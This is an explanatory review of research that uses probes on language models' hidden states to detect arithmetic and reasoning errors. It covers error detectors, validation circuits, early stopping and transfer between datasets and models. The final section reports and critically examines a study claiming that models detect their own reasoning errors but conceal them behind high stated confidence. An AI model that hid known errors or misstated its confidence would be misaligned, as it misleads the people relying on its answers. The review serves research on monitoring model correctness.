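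The probe might have been doing the addition itself, since the hidden states also contain the two numbers to be added. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained neural-network probes to read those numbers at layer 5, and the probes got the individual digits right 88% to 100% of the time. If the probes could also add, they should have predicted the total accurately from layer 5, but probes could do that only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues concluded that the probes were probably not solving the sums themselves. They thought it more plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the answer, which the model fails to turn into the right digit.

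This test is good evidence that the probe doesn't do the whole addition itself, but the probe could still be completing a sum that the model has only partly computed. By a late layer, the model may have added the digits in the hundreds column and estimated the carry, so that the probe only has to combine them. Wen and colleagues found both values in Qwen3-4B when it added three ten-digit numbers. Their probes read the last digit of the column's total before the carry with 98.6% accuracy and the incoming carry with 96.8%.

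Wen and colleagues also propose how the model could have most of the right information and still write the wrong digit. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digit depends on the carry from the tens and units columns, which add up to 14 and 11. They contribute 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, and the carry is the whole part, 1. In the proposed explanation, the model estimates this value with some noise and rounds it down. A small error doesn't change the carry when the value is 1.51, but when it is 1.96, a slight overestimate produces a carry of 2 and a digit that is one too high. With the noise fitted to Qwen3-4B's errors, which has a standard deviation of 0.05, this would happen about 21% of the time at 1.96.

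The errors did cluster where the value was close to a whole number, and 93% of the wrong digits at the examined position were off by one. The probe's carry also seems to be less reliable than its column total. A correction formula got 96.0% of digits right using the probe's column total and the true carry, but 90.5% using the true column total and the probe's carry.

On this account, the hidden state behind a wrong digit often lies near the boundary between two digits, with the right digit ranked a close second. A probe could then predict errors by measuring how close the state is to a boundary, even if the model does not encode that the digit is wrong. Wen and colleagues interpret their correctness probe this way. Its accuracy was 82.4%, the lowest of all their probes.

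A probe's training data may also affect how often it finds the right digit when the model writes a wrong one. When Wen and colleagues replaced Qwen3-4B's digits with a probe's guesses at the true ones, the replacements fixed only 32% of the wrong digits. Since 86% of the model's digits were already right, a probe trained on them could do well by mostly copying the model's digits. Sun and colleagues trained their probes on far more errors, so copying would have failed about half the time.

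### Detecting the error

Sun and colleagues built five error detectors. Some used one probe to predict the model's digit and another to predict the true digit, and flagged the sum if the two disagreed. Another was a single classifier trained to tell right sums from wrong ones. Most exceeded 90% accuracy and the best reached about 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were similar for Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, and for a mix of additions and subtractions.

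These figures come from data in which half the sums are wrong. At Gemma's natural error rate of about 1%, a detector that was 95% accurate on both right and wrong sums would raise about five false alarms for every error it caught. Sun and colleagues compared their detectors only with guessing. If the right digit often scores just below the wrong one the model picks, a small gap between the two highest digit scores might reveal many of the same errors without a probe.

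The right result is sometimes much harder to find. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) probed models that had answered wrongly and found the right result for 56.8% of subtraction errors, 26.3% of multiplication errors and 94.4% of division errors. They counted a success if the probe at any layer was right, so these percentages are probably high.

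*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) covers two much larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had to recall two numerical facts and add them. When the models failed, the two numbers were often readable from the hidden states, but the sum was almost entirely absent. The sum appeared 10 to 16 times as often when the models answered correctly. In the failures, the models apparently never formed the right sum, rather than forming it and not stating it.

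### Word problems and second attempts

Sun and colleagues next used word problems from GSM8K that need only addition. They replaced the numbers with new ones between 100 and 999 and had Gemma write every calculation in a fixed form, such as <771+611=1382>. In one problem, four amounts of flour add up to 2,645 pounds, but the model got 2,745.

They took one calculation from each solution, 685 in total. They used the first wrong calculation if there was one, and otherwise the first calculation. Detectors trained on these steps were 80% to 90% accurate in the last layers. Some of this accuracy could come from position, because every correct example was the first calculation in its solution, while a wrong one could come later. The detectors trained on bare sums could not have learned this shortcut, and they still reached about 85% on the word problems. When Gemma could write its steps in its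 own words, the best detector was 72% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sun and colleagues then used a detector trained on bare sums to decide when the model should try again. It flagged 200 of the 685 steps, and 178 of those 200 were wrong. After each flagged step they inserted a remark, such as "That step looks suspicious", and had the model redo the calculation. The two most effective remarks each corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. A longer remark that promised to compute the sum step by step corrected only 6.2%.

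Probes could read the true digit in 80% to 90% of the steps, far more often than the model produced the right answer. Wen and colleagues tried a version of this method that redid one digit at a time. It fixed 0.08% to 17.6% of wrong digits, depending on the model, and overall accuracy fell in all three models tested.

### Approving someone else's wrong sum

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, studied models that judge a solution instead of writing one. In a typical problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution gives the sum and then the final answer, and the model has to complete the phrase "The above reasoning is" with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". The researchers planted errors in three ways:

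- In the sum: 5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples.
- In the answer: 5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples.
- In both: 5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples.

They paired each flawed solution with a correct one and gave credit only if the model judged both correctly. A model that always answers "valid" therefore scores zero, and random verdicts would score 25%.

| Model | Error in the sum | Error in the answer | Same error in both |
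|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

All four models predicted the right total every time when the text stopped after "5 + 8 =". Yet Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was nearly perfect when the error appeared in one place, failed on almost 97% of pairs when the same wrong number appeared twice.

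### Finding the circuit behind a verdict

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for circuits to see how the models reach their verdicts. Each layer of a model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP, which processes each token's hidden state separately. Many connections link these components across layers. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on one task.

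Activation patching tests whether a component belongs in the circuit. Researchers run the model on a flawed solution and save the component's output. They then run it on the correct version, replacing the component's output with the saved one. If the verdict moves towards "invalid", the component helps carry the information that something is wrong. Suppose the score for "invalid" minus the score for "valid" is 2 on the flawed solution and −3 on the correct one. If patching one component raises the −3 to −1, that component accounts for 2 points of the 5-point difference.

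Testing every connection like this would take too long, so Bertolazzi and colleagues used an approximation called edge attribution patching. For each connection, it multiplies the difference in activations between the two runs by the gradient, which measures how quickly the verdict's score changes with that activation. This estimates every connection's effect using only the two runs and one backward pass (the gradient calculation used in training).

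They ranked the connections by estimated effect, started with the top 100, and added 20 at a time until the circuit reproduced between 99% and 101% of the score difference. They repeated this for eight wordings of the problem and kept the connections that recurred. For errors in the sum, Qwen2.5-1.5B's final circuit had 245 connections, a tiny fraction of the total.

### Why a repeated error escapes

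Most of the important connections were in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. Several involved what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, attention heads that respond to whether the digits of the sum and the answer match. When the sum is written as 16 and the answer as 13, one such head in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B links the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. It links both pairs of digits when both numbers are 13, which is correct, and also when both are 16, which is wrong.

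A model that relies on these heads can catch an error that appears in only one place without adding 5 and 8, because the two numbers in the text differ. If the same wrong number appears twice, the heads have no mismatch to detect. The high scores for single errors are therefore weak evidence that the models checked the arithmetic.

The researchers took solutions with a repeated error and replaced the attention patterns of a few consistency heads with patterns from solutions in which the numbers differed. All four models became much better at detecting the error. However, they also multiplied the inserted patterns by more than three, which gave the heads more influence than they normally have.

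### A total that comes too late

The models can compute that 5 + 8 is 13, so they could in principle compare this with the 16 in the text. Bertolazzi and colleagues argue that the models compute the total too late for this comparison. The circuits that compute it were mostly in the higher layers, and a linear probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B could decode the right total only there. The consistency heads were around the middle of that model's 28 layers, before the total is fully available.

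The model can't send this result back to its earlier layers. A head in layer 12 can use only what previous tokens had computed before that layer, so if the right total is ready at layer 22, later tokens can use it only in the layers above. The architecture still allows a proper check through a second comparison in those higher layers, but these models seem not to have learned one.

To get around this, the researchers took the hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum and added it to the state at layer 1 at the second digit. This gave the early layers a result that normally comes too late for them to use. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, while its accuracy on errors in the sum alone barely fell. If the change had simply pushed the model towards answering "invalid", the model would also have rejected correct solutions, provided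 the researchers applied the same change to those. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-mini also improved a lot, and Llama-3.2-3B improved less.

Timing is probably only part of the explanation. Probes could already partly read the total in the middle layers of Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Phi-3-mini was the best of the four models at catching repeated errors, which fits the timing explanation, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was the worst. Having the total in earlier layers doesn't help a model catch errors if the heads that determine its verdict don't use it.

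The circuits are also better evidence about how the models catch errors than about how they miss them, because the researchers built the circuits from pairs that the models had judged correctly. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that this can make a large difference when they tested several circuits for a task in which GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, chooses between two names. Those circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The explanation for why the models miss repeated errors therefore depends mainly on the low detection scores and the interventions.

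It may also apply only to quick verdicts. All four models were small, the sums used single-digit numbers, and the models gave their verdict as the next word. If a model writes out 5 + 8 = 13 first, the right total is already in the text, and even its earliest layers can use it.

### Writing a wrong sum and approving one

When Gemma writes 937 for 652 + 185, it ranks the wrong hundreds digit, 9, above the right one, 8. Overriding the model's choice of digit can sometimes repair this kind of error. Wen and colleagues used probes for the column total and the carry in Qwen3-4B, and overrode digits that were inconsistent with both. This fixed about 30% of the model's wrong digits and changed only about 2% of the right ones.

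Qwen2.5-1.5B approves 5 + 8 = 16 even though it would write 13 if it had to complete the equation. It makes this mistake because its verdict depends on whether the two numbers in the text match, and both are 16.

The detectors that Sun and colleagues built predict whether Gemma's next digit will be wrong, while the probe that Bertolazzi and colleagues trained reads the right total and doesn't detect errors by itself. To use that probe as an error detector, someone would have to compare its 13 with the 16 in the text, which the model itself fails to do.

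## Probes for long reasoning and their transfer to new tasks

A reasoning model working on a competition problem may change its answer several times before it stops. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a probe could distinguish correct intermediate answers from wrong ones. They used six open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters: QwQ-32B, and five Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained further on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1.

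### Right and wrong answers within a trace

Suppose a model solving the cosine problem first gets n = 28, then writes "Wait", corrects the missing minus sign and gets n = 152. Zhang and colleagues would cut this trace at "Wait", and Gemini 2.0 Flash would label the first piece's answer wrong and the second's right. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model they studied most closely, produced 6,259 such pieces for 1,000 MATH problems. About 77% of its intermediate answers were right.

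The probe reads one hidden state per piece, at the last token and the last layer. It is a small network with two layers:

p = σ(ReLU(**e**W₁ + **b**₁)W₂ + b₂)

Here **e** is the hidden state, the W and b terms are learned weights and constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output p is the estimated probability that the answer is right. Because right answers outnumber wrong ones, the loss multiplies their contribution by w × α. The factor w is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, about 0.3 in this case, and Zhang and colleagues tuned α.

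For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.80 on AIME, an American school competition, but only 0.67 on KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. Probes on larger models tended to do better. The probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B exceeded 0.9 on AIME, though that test had just 30 problems. The calibration error was below 0.1 in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset and never above 0.14, so the predicted probabilities were usually close to the actual share of right answers.

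These AUROCs pool answers to many different problems, so some of the signal may be problem difficulty. The model also computes its next token from the same hidden state that the probe reads. If the model tends to continue with "Wait" after a wrong answer, the probe may partly be detecting that the model is about to express doubt.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict whether an answer would be right before the model had finished writing it, using the hidden state at the end of each paragraph leading up to the answer. Accuracy on MATH was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning, 69% halfway and 74% near the end, compared with 79% at the answer itself. All three earlier figures are below the roughly 77% that always predicting "right" would score. The weighted loss makes the probe give up some accuracy to catch more wrong answers, so AUROC is the fairer measure, and it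 also rose as the answer approached.

The signal was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model from the same family as R1-Distill-Llama-8B, even when the comparison covered only final answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning may strengthen the signal. However, the ordinary model wrote one short solution per problem, so its probe had roughly 1,000 training examples instead of 6,000. Yuan and colleagues also found a usable signal in ordinary Qwen models, which were not trained on long reasoning.

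### Stopping early

If a probe can detect that an answer is right, the model could stop there instead of checking it again. Zhang and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 500 MATH problems and ended each trace at the first intermediate answer whose predicted probability of being correct passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With 0.85, it wrote 24% fewer tokens and accuracy fell to 88.2%, or about two fewer problems solved.

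Zhang and colleagues compared using the probe to decide when to stop with stopping every trace after a fixed number of answers. Using a similar number of tokens, the model got about 82.5% of problems right with the fixed rule and 87.4% with the probe. They conclude that the model has information about correctness that it fails to use efficiently. The savings show that much of the rechecking was unnecessary, but a score that reflected only difficulty could also beat the fixed rule, by stopping early on easy problems and letting the model continue on hard ones. It would be a better test to compare the probe with a simple rule based on the text, such as stopping once the model has reached the same answer twice.

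A probe can also help decide when to abandon a reasoning trace. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate, at every token, the chance that the final answer will be right, and they halt the trace when this estimate falls below a threshold. They object to labels for intermediate answers because a model may later replace a right answer with a wrong one, or the reverse. This objection matters when deciding whether to abandon a trace, but it matters less for Zhang and colleagues' rule, which returns the intermediate answer itself.

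Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, solved 16% of the OlympiadBench problems on its own. When Davidov and colleagues set the threshold so that the model abandoned 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the baselines. For Qwen2.5, which solved 43% on its own, the figures were 91% and 75%. Some of this improvement probably comes from abandoning the hardest problems, which is useful in practice but does not require detecting a mistake in the reasoning.

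### ReProbe and process reward models

An intermediate answer can be right even when an earlier step is wrong, so neither of these probes checks the steps. The usual tool for checking steps is a process reward model, a separate language model trained to score each step of a solution. Its training labels come from people, a stronger model, or rollouts.

Developers often use these scores to choose among several solutions to the same problem. A common method is to compare each solution's lowest step score. If one solution's steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and another's score 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, developers using this method choose the second because its lowest score is higher. They can also use the scores to guide a search in which the model proposes several versions of the next step and continues only from those with the highest scores.

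A process reward model takes only the text as input and requires running a second language model. *ReProbe*, by Ni and colleagues, instead uses numbers that the original model computed while writing the text. They tried using the hidden states from all layers as input. They also tried combining attention weights, which measure how strongly each token draws on the five tokens before it, with the scores (logits) of the most likely next tokens.

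They sampled three traces for each of 10,800 problems from PRM800K, about 32,000 in total. DeepSeek-R1 labelled the steps in one version, and the model labelled its own steps in the other. All the training problems were mathematical, but the tests also covered planning (trips, meetings and calendars) and general-knowledge questions that take several steps to answer.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting wrong steps in Qwen3-8B's reasoning. Both ReProbe rows use the model's own labels.

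| Method | Mathematics | Planning and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.129 | 0.368 |
| Probability of the text under Qwen3-8B | 0.174 | 0.418 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 0.281 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.514 | 0.595 |
| ReProbe, attention weights and logits | 0.461 | 0.618 |
| ReProbe, hidden states | 0.498 | 0.667 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was the best of the eight process reward models that Ni and colleagues tested. ReProbe, which has fewer than 10 million parameters, nearly matched it in mathematics and beat it elsewhere. Its advantage was clearest in planning, where it outscored every process reward model on all three tasks. One process reward model did slightly better than ReProbe on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and the best of them also beat it on formal-style undergraduate proofs. The self-labelled probe did a little better on average than the probe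 trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels, even though DeepSeek-R1 also provided the test labels, which should have favoured the latter.

Training data may explain part of this result. ReProbe was trained on traces from Qwen3-8B, the model it was tested on, while the process reward models were trained mostly on other models' solutions. Training a text-only verifier on the same 32,000 traces would show how much of ReProbe's advantage comes from hidden states. The comparison also covers only verifiers of up to 8 billion parameters, and large reasoning models can be considerably better critics.

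An earlier version of the study provides some evidence that the attention-based probe and a process reward model capture different information. Compared with the process reward model alone, combining the two raised the score from 0.586 to 0.613 on MATH and from 0.613 to 0.674 on GSM8K. However, averaging two imperfect scores often helps even when both rely on similar information.

Finding wrong steps more accurately did little to improve the choice of final solution. In that earlier version, Qwen3-8B got 59.8% right on average across eight datasets with one attempt per problem. Choosing among several attempts with the attention-based probe raised this to 62.8%, compared with 61.5% for the best process reward models. But choosing the solution to which Qwen3-8B gave the highest probability reached 62.7%. A perfect selector would have reached 72.1%.

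### Transfer between mathematics datasets

Zhang and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others. The table shows the AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the calibration error in brackets.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
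| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes trained on either GSM8K or MATH worked almost as well on the other. On AIME, the MATH probe ranked answers nearly as well as a probe trained on AIME (0.76 against 0.80), but its calibration error rose to 0.28, probably in part because only 35% of the intermediate answers on AIME were right, compared with 77% on MATH. A probe trained on mostly right answers tends to overestimate the chance that an answer is right when most are wrong. A threshold of 0.85 chosen on MATH could therefore stop AIME traces at many wrong answers. Adjusting the probe's constant term on a few labelled AIME answers might fix much of this without changing the ranking.

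Davidov and colleagues' estimates of eventual success also transferred between GSM8K and OlympiadBench, and Sun and colleagues found that detectors trained on bare sums worked on word problems. But probes do not always transfer within mathematics. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes for seven reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on labelled solutions from ProcessBench, then applied them to the models' own reasoning. The AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and from 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K. At 0.31, the probe usually gave right solutions a higher error score than wrong ones.

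The main change was from reading a solution in a prompt to writing one. Unfamiliar problems cannot explain the result, since ProcessBench draws on both GSM8K and MATH. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also note that some of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's "wrong" answers on GSM8K were just badly formatted, which lowered its probe's score.

To improve on a single score, they recorded how the probe's output changed from token to token and trained a second classifier on features of this curve, such as how often it crossed its average. When they left out one of the seven MATH categories during training and tested on it, this classifier beat the single score in 38 of 49 cases, by 6.3 AUROC points on average. But for the five Qwen and Llama models, it gave no improvement when trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, or the reverse.

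Google's two Gemma models gained 24.3 and 56.6 points on GSM8K. The original probe must have scored below 0.44 to leave room for a 56.6-point gain, so part of that gain must have come from the second classifier learning to reverse the probe's scores.

The curve was almost as informative after the first 5% of the reasoning as after all of it. Few models will have made their decisive mistake by then, so the early signal seems more likely to reflect how hard the problem is for the model. This would also help explain why probes transfer between mathematics datasets. A direction in the hidden states that marks hard problems could be useful on GSM8K, MATH and AIME, even if it carried no information about which step was wrong. Comparing the probe's scores on right and wrong attempts at the same problem, from a dataset it had not seen, would test this directly.

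### Transfer to other subjects

The results are more contradictory when the subject changes. Zhang and colleagues' mathematics probes scored only 0.56 and 0.63 on KnowLogic, but even a probe trained on KnowLogic scored only 0.67, so there was little signal to transfer. The KnowLogic probe ranked mathematical answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.81, although its probabilities were unreliable. Yuan and colleagues had less success with their MATH probes, which scored 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, while probes trained on ARC-Challenge scored 0.63 to 0.69.

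Orgad, Toker and colleagues ran the broadest early test in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). It covered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten datasets, including trivia, film reviews, common-sense reasoning and arithmetic. The researchers located the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, and trained a linear probe on the hidden state there. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, probing at the answer instead of at the last token of the response raised the AUROC on trivia questions from 0.71 to 0.85.

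Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. Most scores were above 0.5, but the transferred probes rarely beat a simple baseline that needs no hidden states, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. This makes the scores weaker evidence of a general error signal than they would otherwise be. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts about trivia and film roles, or using common sense to resolve ambiguous sentences. Orgad and colleagues could not explain why transfer from trivia to arithmetic differed from transfer in the opposite direction.

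They also scored transfer generously, as the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 counted as 0.7. This is reasonable for testing whether two tasks share a direction in the hidden states, but someone using the probe on a new task would not know to reverse its scores. Such reversals occurred in *The Confidence Manifold*, a 2026 study. Its probes trained on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a set of factual and made-up answers. A probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99, so HaluEval had a strong signal of its own that the TruthfulQA probes did not capture.

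ReProbe transferred from mathematics to planning, which seems to contradict Orgad and colleagues, but the two experiments tested different kinds of transfer. On every task, Ni and colleagues asked whether a step was valid, and they had Qwen3-8B put each step on its own line. A probe could therefore learn signs of a bad step that look much the same in algebra and in a travel plan. Orgad and colleagues moved between tasks as different as recalling a name and judging the tone of a film review, where wrong answers have little in common. ReProbe also used more data, more layers and a more flexible architecture. Output probabilities alone are unlikely to explain its transfer, because it scored far above the baseline that used the text's probability.

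*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such results by proposing that models have some directions that separate true from false across many domains and others that do so only within one. A probe trained on a single domain may learn either kind or a mixture. In the paper's experiments, the similarity between two probes' directions, adjusted for how the hidden states vary, almost fully predicted how well one probe would work on the other's domain. Steering also worked better with the domain-specific directions, so a probe that detects errors across many domains may be a poor guide to what causes the model's answers.

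These results are about the truth of statements and may not extend to reasoning. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) varied the difficulty of tasks within a fixed domain and found that truth probes transferred much less well once a task took a few steps of computation. A probe that detects false statements about cities may therefore not detect false intermediate results.

In these studies, probes often still pick up some signal when the subject changes, but how much seems to depend on how similar the tasks are. Scoring above chance is not enough for a probe that is supposed to catch errors.

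### Probes that recognise the dataset

One possible remedy for poor transfer is to train the probe on several datasets at once. Orgad and colleagues suggest this, and *The Confidence Manifold* proposes it as a fix for reversed scores. The risk is that the probe learns to recognise which dataset an example comes from.

A probe by Sahoo and colleagues told three kinds of reasoning apart, but each kind came from a different benchmark. The probe read the last token of the question, before the model had written any reasoning, so it could not have been detecting how the model reasoned. Limiting the test to two benchmarks with four answer options per question did not separate the kind of reasoning from the benchmark, because the two benchmarks still differed in vocabulary and subject.

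Sahoo and colleagues also found that steering along the probe's direction corrected 40.0% of wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions. But they tested at most 15 questions, which is too few to distinguish a small effect from no effect.

An error probe can have a milder form of the same problem. For example, a test set might combine 100 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's intermediate answers from MATH, 77 of them right, with 100 from AIME, 35 of them right. A probe that only detects AIME problems would give every AIME answer the same high error score and every MATH answer the same low one. Of the 9,856 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, it would order 5,005 correctly, tie on 4,046 and order 805 backwards. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC would be (5,005 + 2,023) / 9,856, or about 0.71, even though it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either dataset.

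Testing each dataset separately exposes a probe that recognises only the dataset, because it scores 0.5 on each one. Training on many datasets is still worthwhile, and balancing right and wrong answers within each one means that recognising the dataset no longer helps the probe in training. Ni and colleagues found that variety helped even within a single collection, where a probe trained on 2,000 very different problems did better than one trained on 2,000 similar ones.

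### Transfer between models

A standard probe works only on the model it was trained on. Hidden states differ in length between models, and even when the lengths match, the same position may represent something different. To use ReProbe on a new model, researchers have to collect traces from that model and retrain the probe.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around this by describing each example through its similarity to a fixed set of other examples, called anchors. They run both models on the same 300 anchor problems. For a new problem, they join the hidden states from all layers into one long list **u** and measure its angle to the corresponding list **v** for each anchor:

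angle = arccos(**u** · **v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖))

An angle of 0 means that the two lists point in the same direction. Every problem has 300 angles, whatever the size of the model, and the angle in each position always refers to the same anchor. A probe trained on one model's angles can therefore work on another's without labelled examples from the new model.

Bakker and Louizos tested probes on MATH with four models of 4 to 12 billion parameters from different developers. Their probe averaged the hidden states over the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicted whether the solution would be correct. Trained and tested on the same model, it had an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.779 for a standard probe. Averaged over all the tasks they tried, probes moved to a different model kept at least 85% of the amount by which the same-model AUROC exceeded 0.5. At 85%, an AUROC of 0.818 would fall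 to about 0.77.

This is good evidence that different models organise information about their own answers in similar ways. In mathematics, the shared information may again be about problem difficulty, since a solution often contains no error yet after 128 tokens, and problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. The result is weaker evidence on whether a probe for invalid steps would transfer.

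How reliably probes transferred varied by task. On TruthfulQA questions with two options, where the probe had to predict the correct option, its AUROC fell from 0.891 on the model it was trained on to 0.725 on another. Bakker and Louizos found that a transferred probe can fail even when a new probe trained on the target model works well. Their method transfers a probe without labelled examples from the new model, but checking whether the transfer worked still requires some.

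## High stated confidence in wrong solutions

Yuan and colleagues compared what a probe detects in a model's hidden states with the model's stated confidence. One of their problems was to find how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. Qwen2.5-3B calculated a daily total of 260 litres, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 and answered 7,800. Its stated confidence was 5 out of 5, but the probe gave the solution an error score of 0.93.

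Yuan and colleagues draw two conclusions that their data do not establish. They conclude from results like this that models detect their own reasoning errors and conceal them. They also conclude, from the failure of four ways of using the signal to get better answers, that the signal reflects errors but plays no part in causing or preventing them.

### Confidence ratings and probe scores

Nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters solved problems from MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. For each model, Yuan and colleagues trained a logistic probe on the last token of 100 solutions. They tested five of the probes on 200 other problems.

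| Model | Problems solved | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 39% | 0.94 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.76 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.96 | not tested |
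| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.98 | not tested |

The cross-validated scores range from 0.67 to 0.98. Yuan and colleagues suggest that they dip at 7 and 14 billion parameters because mid-sized models make fewer and less systematic errors. Alternatively, the scores may be higher for the other models because more of their solutions were cut off by the token limit, which was 512 in some runs and 1,024 in others. A solution that is cut off has no answer and counts as wrong, and a probe on its last token could easily detect that it is unfinished. Cutoffs might also explain why Qwen2.5-72B reportedly solved fewer problems than Qwen2.5-3B and about half as many as Qwen2.5-14B, which is hard to believe of the largest model in the family.

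All five models with scores above 0.9 solved 53% of their problems or fewer, which would fit this explanation. It would also fit that the probe needed only ten training problems to reach an AUROC of 0.92 for Qwen2.5-3B, which suggests that the two groups of solutions probably differ in a large and simple way. Yuan and colleagues do not report how many solutions were unfinished, but the effect can be large. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin found that 60.6% of a model's answers to GSM8K problems counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could read were correct.

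Yuan and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer from 1 to 5 and reply with just the number. The ratings averaged 4.87 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-3B, the ratings separated correct from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.95 for the probe, 0.82 for agreement among five sampled solutions, and 0.72 for the probability the model gave to its answer being true. About 65% of the wrong solutions had both a confidence rating of at least 4 and an error score above 0.5.

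The two averages look almost the same, but the ratings still help somewhat to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. If every rating were a 4 or a 5, these averages would mean that 87% of correct solutions and 55% of wrong ones got a 5. The AUROC would then be 0.66, almost exactly what Yuan and colleagues measured. Someone who knew that this model nearly always answers 5 could treat a 4 as a warning. The probe also had the advantage of training on 100 labelled solutions, while the model had to give a number at once, without writing out any checks.

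### Signals in the first step

Yuan and colleagues base their claim of concealment mainly on the first step of each solution. On 89 solutions by Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the hidden state at the end of this step predicted whether the solution was correct with an AUROC of 0.79. This was nearly as good as a probe on the last token of the full solution, which scored 0.80 in this test. A text classifier that read only the first step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues call the 0.20 difference between the first-step probe and the classifier the concealment gap, and infer that the model "knows" from the start whether its reasoning will succeed. The estimate is imprecise, since the 95% interval for the first-step probe runs from 0.63 to 0.84.

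The text classifier only counts words, so its low score is weak evidence that the text contains no sign of an error. Given the whole solution about the cows, it could detect the number 30 but could not use the fact that a week has seven days to find the mistake, which any reader can see.

Kirin found that a fine-tuned text classifier predicted whether a model's answers were correct about as well as a probe of the model's hidden states. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs its 48 layers four times for every token. It answered logic puzzles that state some facts and rules and ask whether a further statement is true, false or unknown. The probe used the first 48 tokens of each answer, and Kirin left out answers that had already stated a conclusion by then. The probe scored 0.76, and DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned to predict correctness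 from the same text, scored 0.77. A simpler classifier based on counts of words and letter sequences scored 0.64, and comparing the probe with that classifier alone would have suggested that the hidden states contained a good deal that the text did not.

Another fine-tuned text reader, based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored only 0.55, which shows that one reader's failure proves little. DeBERTa's result also depends on the labels. Ouro-RLTT sometimes kept writing after it had answered and later gave a different answer. When Kirin labelled each solution by its first answer instead of its last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.52 and the probe scored 0.78. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, which Kirin labelled by the first answer from the outset, DeBERTa scored 0.70 and the probe 0.68.

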